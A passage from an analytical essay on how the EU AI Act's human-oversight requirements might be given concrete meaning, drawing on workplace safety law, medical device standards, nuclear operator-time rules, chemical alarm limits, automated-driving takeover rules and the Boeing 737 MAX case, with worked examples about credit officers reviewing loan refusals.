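Some people think error counts leave out much of what human intervention is for. A refused applicant may want to explain to somebody that she missed payments because she was in hospital. She may want reasons she can dispute, and a person who has to answer for the decision. She may also object to a machine deciding her future even if it is right about her. Sterz and colleagues based their definition on reducing risk, but acknowledge that others could base one on human autonomy or accountability.

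Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a similar choice, to tolerate some human error so that people keep making the decisions. Someone who makes that choice could reasonably keep Reviewer B when the system's error rate is 1%, despite the 49 extra errors. In court, the case for a human judge depends even less on counting errors. A clerk can check whether a document is missing, but as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, only another legal procedure can establish that a judgment was wrong.

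But a human reviewer doesn't automatically provide any of these benefits. An officer who approves refusals in batches doesn't hear any applicant's explanation, and putting a human name on the letter doesn't show the applicant more respect. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions the common assumption that accountability is preserved as long as a person reviews the output. Green goes further and warns that oversight policies can help vendors and agencies avoid accountability by letting them blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

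Green would instead require a government agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process and could reject it. This process suits a welfare office better than a private lender, which has no electorate, but a financial supervisor could demand the same evidence from lenders before they start using a system.

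Accuracy and the right to be heard conflict less if people review only the decisions that applicants contest. Suppose the improved system wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 people, and 500 people object, including 60 of those 100. Wrong refusals make up 12% of the files that Reviewer B reads, so she needs a d/f of only about 7. She corrects 30 wrong refusals and reverses about four correct ones, which leaves around 74 errors, compared with 149 if she reviewed every refusal. Everyone who objected gets a hearing, but the 40 wrongly refused applicants who did not object don't get a hearing or a loan.

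## How workplace safety and medical devices gave "reasonable" and "acceptable" a meaning

Employers and makers of medical devices have faced the same difficulty as the lender for decades. The law told them to make a workplace or a product safe enough, usually without giving a figure, and somebody had to work out how safe that was. Their history offers some evidence on whether a relative standard can become predictable and who makes it so.

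### "Reasonably practicable" in British workplaces

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires British employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament did not define the phrase, but the courts had already interpreted it in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when the side of an underground road collapsed, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the road. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is so much larger than the risk that there is a "gross disproportion" between them. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

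This is stricter than the Hand formula, which required the lender to hire a second reviewer for 60,000 a year only if she caught at least 30% of the wrong refusals its officers missed. If costs had to be more than three times the benefits to count as grossly disproportionate, the lender would have to hire her even if she caught only 10%, which would prevent 20,000 of harm.

Under section 40, an employer accused of an offence must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden of proof to the prosecution, but the minister, Harold Walker, refused, replying that employers would already have considered which precautions were practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). The rule gives employers a good reason to do the calculation beforehand and keep a record of it. Article 26 of the AI Act has no similar rule for deployers,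 so an authority that considered three minutes per refusal too short would probably have to prove it.

The national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), supplied most of the practical detail. In guidelines for its inspectors, HSE noted that the courts had given little guidance on what the phrase means and that *Edwards* was the key case. Inspectors therefore mostly compared an employer's precautions with "relevant good practice", which includes official codes, HSE's own guidance and some industry standards. HSE settles what counts as good practice in discussions with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. An employer that follows it rarely needs to calculate risks and costs itself, and one that prefers another method must show that it works at least as well.

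A small workshop can therefore comply without knowing what "gross disproportion" means. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the workshop must fit one, even if the machine runs only briefly.

HSE also told inspectors that a practice may be inadequate even if the whole industry follows it, and that they should ignore whether a particular employer can afford a precaution. Under the same approach, a lender could not defend three-minute reviews by pointing to its competitors or its thin profits. But HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* warned staff not to enforce a higher standard merely because a few ambitious firms had adopted it. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test.

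### The tolerability figures

HSE's best-known numbers for tolerable risk resulted from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because he thought risk evaluation should be based on public opinion and the public had too little information to form an opinion.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, applies the resulting framework to other hazards. A worker's risk of death should not normally exceed 1 in 1,000 a year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. Below 1 in a million, HSE considers the risk broadly acceptable for both groups and doesn't usually ask for further precautions, although employers must still take any that are reasonably practicable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable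 only if the employer has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

The middle region is very wide. For a company with 5,000 workers, it runs from five deaths a year to one death every 200 years. In 1999/2000, the risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and 1 in 21,000 in construction, so even dangerous industries were well inside the middle region. HSE accepted that its upper limits "rarely bite". The figures are therefore enough to decide only extreme cases, and the rest have to be judged by good practice.

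When good practice doesn't cover a risk, employers and inspectors can compare the costs and benefits of a precaution in money. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so a precaution that prevents one death every hundred years is worth £10,000 a year. HSE lists rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors for how far costs can exceed benefits. The inspectors started from a factor of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. With a factor of three, the employer would have to spend up to £30,000 a year on the precaution. HSE did not turn these factors into a general formula, and the courts have not given authoritative guidance on what counts as "gross" disproportion.

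Ministers in effect decided one of the limits. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That criterion goes back to a group of installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. Critics of the AI standards committees want roughly the same division of labour, in which engineers estimate the risk and politicians decide whether people have to bear it.

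### Objections from Brussels and the nuclear industry

The European Commission thought the British wording gave employers too much leeway, and took the UK to the Court of Justice in 2005. The EU directive on workplace safety says employers must ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to work, without adding "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2007), case C-127/05, the Court dismissed the action. It held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown the British wording to be in breach.

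The judgment was a weaker endorsement of British law than HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) suggests. HSE welcomed it as upholding a key element of that law, but McDonald's *Being reasonable* explains that the Commission lost because its argument was not clear enough or well enough supported by evidence. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, also recommended dismissing the case but had reservations about giving employers a defence on more than technical grounds.

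British lawyers still disagree about the test. In a 2011 case about hearing loss among knitting-factory workers, a Supreme Court judge called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed nuclear regulation for the government, found that many people in the industry wanted the meaning of "reasonably practicable" settled, and that current interpretations encouraged excessive caution. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk.

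The taskforce also wanted new legislation to replace the gross disproportion test with one of what is proportionate to the risk. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) welcomes the idea, which his law firm had proposed to the taskforce. According to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the government responded in March 2026 by promising an independent expert panel on how regulators and industry should interpret the tolerability framework.

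Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* reports that some safety practitioners complain that ALARP has come to mean as low as the regulator will permit. This is a predictable drawback of HSE's method, because firms that learn what the law means from the regulator will find it hard to tell the regulator it is wrong. But the complaint comes mainly from people who pay for precautions, and people who live near a reactor may view excessive caution differently.

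### One in a thousand in the United States

American judges themselves supplied a number for workplace risk. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, because benzene causes leukaemia. The agency's statute required it to protect workers from toxic substances as far as feasible, and defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment.

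In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the benzene case, the Supreme Court set the new limit aside by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five, reasoned that "safe" does not mean risk-free. OSHA therefore had to show that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit before it could impose a lower one.

Stevens wrote, for example, that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. But a reasonable person might well consider it significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour carried a one in a thousand chance of death. He did not mean these figures as a "mathematical straitjacket", and he left OSHA to judge risks in the millionfold range between them.

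OSHA later used the judges' illustration as a benchmark, treating a 1 in 1,000 risk of death over a 45-year working life as clearly significant. In 1987 it reissued the limit of one part per million, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. By then, benzene workers had waited nine years for the lower limit.

The American benchmark and HSE's upper limit for workers are both 1 in 1,000, but the American figure covers 45 years, which makes it about 1 in 45,000 a year, while HSE's applies to every year. OSHA also uses its figure to justify regulating a hazard, whereas HSE uses its own to identify risks that employers should not normally run at all. A law that set an "acceptable" error rate for AI would likewise have to specify the period, the people exposed and what happens when a system exceeds the rate.

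The justices also disagreed about who should choose. Justice Marshall, in dissent, accused Stevens of inventing a requirement that Congress had not written. Justice Rehnquist, who provided the fifth vote, thought Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic choice between lives and costs to an agency. No other justice joined his opinion.

### "As far as possible" in medical device law

A 1993 European directive on medical devices used stronger wording, requiring manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Most manufacturers relied on ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, because following its European edition meant they were presumed to comply with the directive. The standard's guidance included the principle of reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable, which lets manufacturers take cost into account. The standard also left each manufacturer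 to decide what risk was acceptable, much as the draft AI standard prEN 18228 does now.

In October 2010, a regular review confirmed the standard by a broad majority. The Commission formally objected a month later. The outcome was a new European edition, CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), which kept the requirements unchanged but added a list of seven points on which they differed from the directive. Three of these matter most for human intervention in AI:

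- Manufacturers and certifiers may not apply the ALARP concept "with regard to economic considerations".
- Manufacturers may not use their own criteria of acceptability to avoid reducing a risk or weighing it against the device's benefits.
- Manufacturers may not count the information they give users as a further reduction in risk.

If the same rule on information applied to credit scoring, the lender's supplier could not claim that a warning about automation bias had made wrong refusals less likely. The supplier would have to improve the system or the officers' screen.

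On 31 July 2012 the new edition replaced the old one, which became obsolete the same day, according to Team-NB (2013), an association of the notified bodies that certify devices. Manufacturers selling outside Europe could keep using the international text.

Notified bodies and industry associations then set out their objections in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). They argued that, on a strict reading, manufacturers would not know how far they had to reduce risk before they could sell a product. That might keep safe and affordable devices from patients.

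Suppose an infusion pump has 1,000 dangerous failures a year, each causing harm valued at 10,000, and its maker can add sensors that each catch half of the failures the others miss. Each sensor costs 30,000 a year. The first prevents 500 failures and the tenth prevents about one. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require eight sensors. A gross disproportion test with a factor of three, which requires a sensor unless it costs more than three times the harm it prevents, would require nine. Under a duty to reduce risk as far as possible, the maker would have to keep adding sensors indefinitely, because each would prevent some harm.

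The consensus paper also based a legal argument on the directive's preamble, which required "reducing" risk to be interpreted in light of technical and economic considerations compatible with a high level of protection. That is a good reason to doubt the Commission's interpretation, although the Commission did not accept the paper. Twelve of the 18 people who wrote it came from manufacturers or their associations, which had an obvious interest in having cost considered.

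They proposed that a manufacturer could stop adding safety measures once it had followed a harmonised standard for that type of device. If there was none, it could use another recognised standard or, failing that, its own criteria based on past data, medical practice and the state of the art. It could also stop when further measures no longer improved safety. The manufacturer would have to document its choice. So under this proposal, a duty that sounded absolute still depended on industry standards and sometimes on the manufacturer's own judgement.

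Some advice was less open about cost. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* quotes a 2020 trade article that advised manufacturers to keep any analysis of the economic impact of risk in a separate document. One article can't show how common this advice was. It would have been useless to a British employer, who has to show the court the cost analysis to rely on it.

Years later, in November 2019, manufacturers were still asking how the two tests differed at a webinar held by the certifier BSI, according to its *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019).

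By then, legislators had defined "as far as possible". The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which replaced the 1993 directive in May 2021, requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, the maker of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current, doesn't have to make the current so weak that the unit stops working. The maker of the infusion pump could stop adding sensors once false alarms harmed patients more than the remaining failures did.

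The legislators' definition settles whether a precaution may make treatment worse, but it does not mention price, so it leaves open how much a precaution may cost. If the twentieth sensor had no effect on treatment but made the pump too expensive for most hospitals, a manufacturer could argue that patients would lose the pump's benefits, and a strict regulator could reply that cost is irrelevant. International guidance on the standard says that excessive cost can make a device unavailable, but that cost is not a reason to accept unnecessary risk.

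### When an absolute duty is vaguer than "reasonable"

Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude more generally from this dispute that every company has to stop reducing risk at some point, and that an absolute duty gives it no principled reason for choosing that point. The company will probably look to the "state of the art", which may mean little more than what large companies currently do. Google, for example, said in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, so that it could compete with OpenAI. A test of reasonableness at least requires a company to compare costs and benefits in a way that others can dispute.

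They accept that strict wording can discourage companies from cutting corners, and that a company asked to be reasonable will tend to resolve doubts in its own favour. Part of their remedy is to give safety more weight than cost, as the gross disproportion test does.

The device dispute supports their argument about confusion better than it would support a claim about safety, because nobody in it compared injuries before and after 2012. The stricter wording may have led some manufacturers to add useful precautions, even while their consultants complained.

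The final text of Article 9 of the AI Act combines parts of the drafts that Fraser and Bello y Villarino compared:

| Text | Risks the provider must manage | How far design must reduce them | Test for residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Known and foreseeable | "As far as possible" | "Judged acceptable" |
| Council, 2022 | Those most likely to occur that design or technical information can reasonably reduce | "As far as possible" | "Judged acceptable" |
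| Parliament, 2023 | Reasonably foreseeable | "As far as technically feasible", with experts and stakeholders where relevant | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
| Final Act, 2024 | Known or reasonably foreseeable, if design or technical information can reasonably reduce them | "As far as technically feasible" | "Judged to be acceptable" |

Legislators dropped "as far as possible" from the final Act, a phrase the Commission had read literally in the past. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought "technically feasible" would work only if other references to reasonableness softened it, and legislators left out the reference beside "acceptable". They also moved the involvement of experts and stakeholders into the preamble, where it does not bind providers.

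Courts could also read "feasible" strictly. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the US Supreme Court held that "feasible" in OSHA's statute meant capable of being done, so OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits. A European court could read "technically feasible" the same way. The Act's requirement that measures be "appropriate and targeted" points towards a more flexible reading, but no court has yet had to choose between the two.

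In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann proposed that lawyers interpret the Act using the ALARP principle. Prohibited uses of AI would correspond to HSE's unacceptable region, high-risk uses to the tolerable region and minimal-risk uses to the broadly acceptable region. The provider of a high-risk system would have to keep reducing risk until the next measure was grossly disproportionate to its benefits.

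This would give providers a stopping point and still favour safety. But the Act does not mention gross disproportion, and the Commission rejected the ALARP principle for medical devices. HSE's regions also correspond only loosely to the Act's categories, because HSE places an activity in a region largely according to how likely it is to kill someone, while the Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose. A credit-scoring system is high-risk whether it wrongly refuses 1% of creditworthy applicants or 5%.

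### Harms that nobody reports

British regulators and courts have had a great deal of information about workplace safety. Employers must report certain injuries, diseases and dangerous occurrences to HSE, though Bevan Brittan's *HSE consultation on RIDDOR reform* describes this duty as under review in 2026. Inspectors visit workplaces, and HSE can see in which industries people are dying. Courts have decided cases on "reasonably practicable" since before the 1974 Act. Deaths at work have fallen steeply since the 1970s, but this is weak evidence for the legal test because the decline of mining and heavy industry must explain part of the fall.

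An authority that supervises credit scoring will know much less. The AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents, including breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, but somebody has to notice the breach first. That is harder than noticing a workplace injury, because an applicant may never learn that a model scored her unfairly.

Even with complete records, it would be hard to compare harms. Teichmann notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for bias or intrusions on privacy. HSE could not agree even on how to weigh different deaths, such as whether a child's death should count for more than an elderly person's. It would be harder still to say how many refused loans are as bad as one case of racial discrimination, and many people would reject the comparison.

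The part of the British system that needs the fewest numbers may be the easiest to copy. In 1993, HSE studied crowd safety at Pinner Fair, a London street fair that draws about 50,000 people. Its staff watched workers set up, run and dismantle the rides, compared what they saw with good practice elsewhere, and listened to residents and the police. They ranked the risks on a five-point scale, and the council, the emergency services and the showmen's guild agreed on changes. HSE returned the next year and found significant improvements.

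A financial supervisor could do much the same with lenders by watching officers review refusals at several firms, hearing from refused applicants, and publishing the arrangements it recognises as good practice. Other lenders would then have to follow those arrangements or show that their own worked at least as well. The supervisor would still have to choose how many minutes officers should spend on each file, and for a new kind of system it would have no good practice to start from. For new technology, HSE goes back to weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it, which requires measurements that AI regulators mostly lack.

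## Industries that put numbers on human intervention

Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works, cars and aircraft have dealt with human intervention more directly than HSE did with "reasonably practicable". Several have put figures on how far a design may rely on a person stepping in. Most of these figures limit how much safety a company may claim for a design on the grounds that an operator will notice a problem and deal with it.

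### Half an hour in the nuclear control room

When something breaks in a nuclear reactor, dozens of alarms may go off at once, and the operators need time to work out what has happened. Regulators therefore expect the company that runs the plant to show that automatic systems can keep the reactor within safe limits for about the first 30 minutes without human help. This affects the size of the equipment. For example, the plant may need enough stored cooling water that nobody has to attend to it during that time.

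*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), compares several versions of this rule. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts 30 minutes from the event that starts the trouble, while ONR counts from the moment the control room shows that a safety system is needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site.

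ONR admits that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would give a different answer for every fault and plant. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress and don't yet understand the situation, so early human intervention can be a danger as well as a safeguard. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and, within minutes, cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. ONR lets operators start a safety system early or rescue one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is responding correctly.

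The half hour is a default, and a company can argue for less. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who might be credited with reacting to an alarm much sooner because she is already controlling the load and the right response is always to stop. A company may also have to allow more than 30 minutes. If its analysis shows that a crew would take 40 minutes to diagnose a fault and 10 to deal with it, the plant must be able to last at least 50 minutes without them.

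ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, keeps "approximately 30 minutes" as the time before a company should rely on people, but allows exceptions that the company has "appropriately justified". "Appropriately justified" is still a relative standard, but the company has to make the case for relying on people sooner.

### American response times

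American engineers tried to measure how long nuclear plant operators take to act. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) drew its evidence from exercises in a reactor simulator. The American Nuclear Society later published a standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, with minimum times that a designer must allow before claiming credit for an operator's action. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) explains that the times in the 1994 edition rest on simulator measurements from 1984 and use estimates at the 95% probability level. The minimum times depend on how rare the event is and how many separate manipulations the operator has to make.

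| Expected frequency at one reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

A rare event that needs six manipulations would take 20 + 5 + 6 = 31 minutes, slightly more than the British half hour. For common events, the American times are much shorter.

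Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean nuclear engineering company, think Korea is too cautious in using 30 minutes for every event of the kind they studied. If a pipe leaks at a steady rate, assuming that nobody closes it for 30 minutes rather than seven means planning for more than four times as much lost water. They accept that someone would have to verify the shorter times for Korean plants.

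The American times are based on more data than the British half hour, but outsiders had trouble checking that data. In 1995, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to endorse the standard. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) reports that the committee advised against this because the technical basis was not available for review.

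The NRC had been looking for a time criterion since 1978. Its *Item B-17* describes an early estimate that automating more actions would cost $72 million across 143 plants. The estimate assumed that a trained operator under stress would fail about once in 100 attempts and an automatic control once in 10,000, though the NRC acknowledged very large uncertainties. In 2000 it closed the issue without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the problem.

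The standard still mattered because NRC staff used it to judge companies that wanted to rely on operators. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned that more companies were counting on human action without good evidence. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, tests showed that an emergency pipe could not supply enough cooling water after an earthquake. The company planned for operators to reduce the demand for water by shutting off less important equipment. It assumed they would have time to do this because a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would last at least an hour. The NRC fined the company.

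At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the company assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to switch the source of emergency cooling water after a small leak. It had not tested whether they could do so in the hardest case, in which a valve also failed to close automatically, because its simulator could not reproduce that failure. Its analysis also left out plausible operator errors. The NRC found the evidence inadequate.

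Nuclear reviewers now ask for more than a stated time. Under the NRC's draft guidance on failures of digital safety systems (2020), a company must show that a manual action is "feasible and reliable". For actions during fires, an NRC report calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the actions as far as possible. The current edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), similarly covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of time limits.

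### One failure in ten at chemical plants

Chemical plants and refineries use the probability of human failure to limit how much risk reduction they credit to human intervention. Suppose a fuel tank would overflow once every ten years without intervention, so the company installs an alarm that tells an operator to close a valve. In a well-designed system, HSE typically assumes that the operator will fail to respond correctly one time in ten. If the alarm itself always worked, the tank would then overflow once every 100 years.

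But the alarm can fail too. If the equipment fails 2% of the time and the operator 10%, together they work 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2% of the time. This reduces the risk by a factor of about 8.5, so the tank overflows about once every 85 years. A second alarm may not help much if the same distracted operator has to answer both.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes a risk reduction of up to ten times as "low integrity". A company can claim a larger reduction, but the alarm and the operator's response must then meet a much more demanding engineering standard as a safety system. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, sets the same limit and also includes the operator's action in the calculation. This gives companies a reason to consider an automatic shut-off before claiming that their operators are exceptionally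 reliable.

The one-in-ten figure is a working assumption, and HSE's guidance on alarms leaves specialists to estimate how reliably a person will perform a particular task. HSE's inspectors check whether a company has followed good practice on matters such as training, testing and documentation. The figure also depends on how many alarms the operator receives, because she can't answer nine out of ten correctly if alarms arrive faster than she can read them.

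*ISC Safety Lore*, a bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes how two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had to deal with 275 alarms in the ten minutes before an explosion in 1994. A new alarm came every two to three seconds, and operators cancelled them as a nuisance without necessarily recognising what they meant. The explosion injured 26 people.

EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems, gives workload limits. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* summarises them as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The first limit allows at most 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift. Esso investigators once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift.

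Both limits are necessary because a plant that had no alarms for most of a shift and then 72 in ten minutes would meet the first limit, which is an average, but badly fail the second. A manager could also improve the figures by turning off useful alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* tries to prevent this by recommending that every alarm have a defined response and that the operator have enough time to carry it out.

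The alarm rates are industry guidance, not law, but HSE has endorsed the guide, according to EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*. A company that ignores the rates will therefore find it harder to show an inspector that it follows good practice. Human Factors 101 expects many hazardous plants to struggle to meet the limits.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

Some cars can drive themselves on motorways but sometimes need to ask the driver to take over. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which governments agreed in 2020, if the driver doesn't respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after asking before it begins to stop, and must keep driving safely in the meantime. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

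The evidence suggests that ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not all. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, published in 2017, 26 drivers took between about two and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them. The regulation partly allows for slow drivers by requiring the car to stop by itself if nobody takes over. The car must also monitor whether the driver is available and record its requests to take over, so that investigators can check what happened. Few manufacturers have sold such systems, so there is little accident data to show how well the ten-second rule works.

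The same regulation sets a relative standard for the car's own driving. The car must avoid the collisions that a "competent and careful" human driver would avoid. For some situations, an annex specifies this driver's reaction times. When another car cuts in, the driver is assumed to take 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking. Engineers can test a car against those figures, although a court might find them too generous or too strict for a real person.

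Newer rules depend more on the relative test. The UN's vehicle regulators drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, intended for adoption in 2026, that relies heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases and on audits of those manufacturers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act does not set a takeover time in seconds. British courts have long used almost the same phrase to decide whether a person drove carelessly, so its meaning is more settled than that of "appropriate" in the AI Act. But the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027, and judges have yet to decide what the phrase requires of a machine.

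### What Boeing assumed about its pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a designer counts on human intervention without testing it properly. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. So Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds later.

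Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists four assumptions that Boeing used:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
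- Pilots would act immediately to reduce the increased force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with official rules and guidance. The flight test guide of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would "take immediate action to reduce or eliminate such forces". Partly because of these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That classification determined how much protection the design needed.

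Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator when the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots did not get the other warnings such a fault would set off. According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and considered the result catastrophic.

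On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. At one stage it acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

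On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault. After several unwanted movements, the captain turned off power to the stabiliser motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off for the rest of the flight. The plane landed safely, which shows that pilots could survive the fault. But even this crew did not respond immediately, as Boeing had assumed pilots would.

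In November 2018 the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual telling pilots to use those cut-out switches and leave them off. Four months later, one sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the other. The crew discussed the switches and appear to have used them. By then MCAS had tilted the stabiliser, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the nose up. Shortly before impact, the recorded data suggest that the power was on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

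The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. Among its seven recommendations to the FAA were that Boeing and other manufacturers reassess designs that relied on pilots acting immediately and correctly, considering every alert that might accompany a fault, and that the FAA develop sound methods for testing such assumptions and then write them into its rules and guidance. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found the methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory. But the NTSB reminded the Senate in its testimony that it is not a regulator and can only make recommendations.

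The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too high. Pilots also received new training, but the most important changes made the aircraft depend less on how quickly a pilot reacts.

### Four limits applied to loan refusals

Together, these industries use four kinds of limit on human intervention. The chemical industry caps the credit a company may claim for its operators. Nuclear regulators and the UN driving rules set a time budget. The alarm guide limits workload. The NRC asks for tests with real operators, and the NTSB wanted better tests for pilots. A financial supervisor could use all four for the lender's credit officers, and the draft AI standard's clause on a "reaction timeframe" already points towards a time budget.

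In an invented example, the lender's system recommends 300 refusals a day, of which 12 are wrong. The supervisor decides that no more than three wrong refusals a day may remain after review. It then sets these limits:

- **Time:** tests show that an officer needs 14 minutes to review a file properly.
- **Workload:** no officer may review more than 24 files a day, which takes 5.6 of her seven hours.
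- **Test:** officers must review ordinary files with planted mistakes among them, at their normal pace and with their normal interruptions.
- **Cap:** even if officers do better in the test, the lender may claim that they catch at most half of the wrong refusals they see.

The cap of one half is a judgement. In experiments, reviewers have caught from about an eighth to two thirds of an AI system's errors, so the chemical industry's figure of nine in ten would be far too generous.

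The lender's two officers can read 48 files a day. Suppose they read those closest to the cut-off score, which include eight of the 12 wrong refusals. Even if the officers catch 60% of the planted mistakes in the test, the lender may claim that they catch only half of the eight, or four. That leaves eight of the 12 wrong refusals, well above the limit of three.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals before review | Credit for officers | Wrong refusals left |
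|---|---|---|---|
| Two officers, 48 files | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Thirteen officers, all 300 files | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Thirteen officers, better system | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Two officers, still better system | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The lender can't meet the limit just by hiring more people. Thirteen officers could read every refusal, but the lender could claim credit for only six corrections, so its supplier would also have to halve the system's errors. With two officers, the supplier would have to reduce errors to an average of 4.5 a day, assuming the same share still fell near the cut-off. If the supervisor had used the chemical industry's cap of nine in ten, thirteen officers would have left only 1.2 wrong refusals a day on paper, and the supplier would have had no reason to improve the system.

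These figures count only wrongly refused applicants, so the supervisor would also have to limit how many correct refusals the officers reverse. The supervisor would need to repeat the test after a major update.

### Where lending differs from a control room

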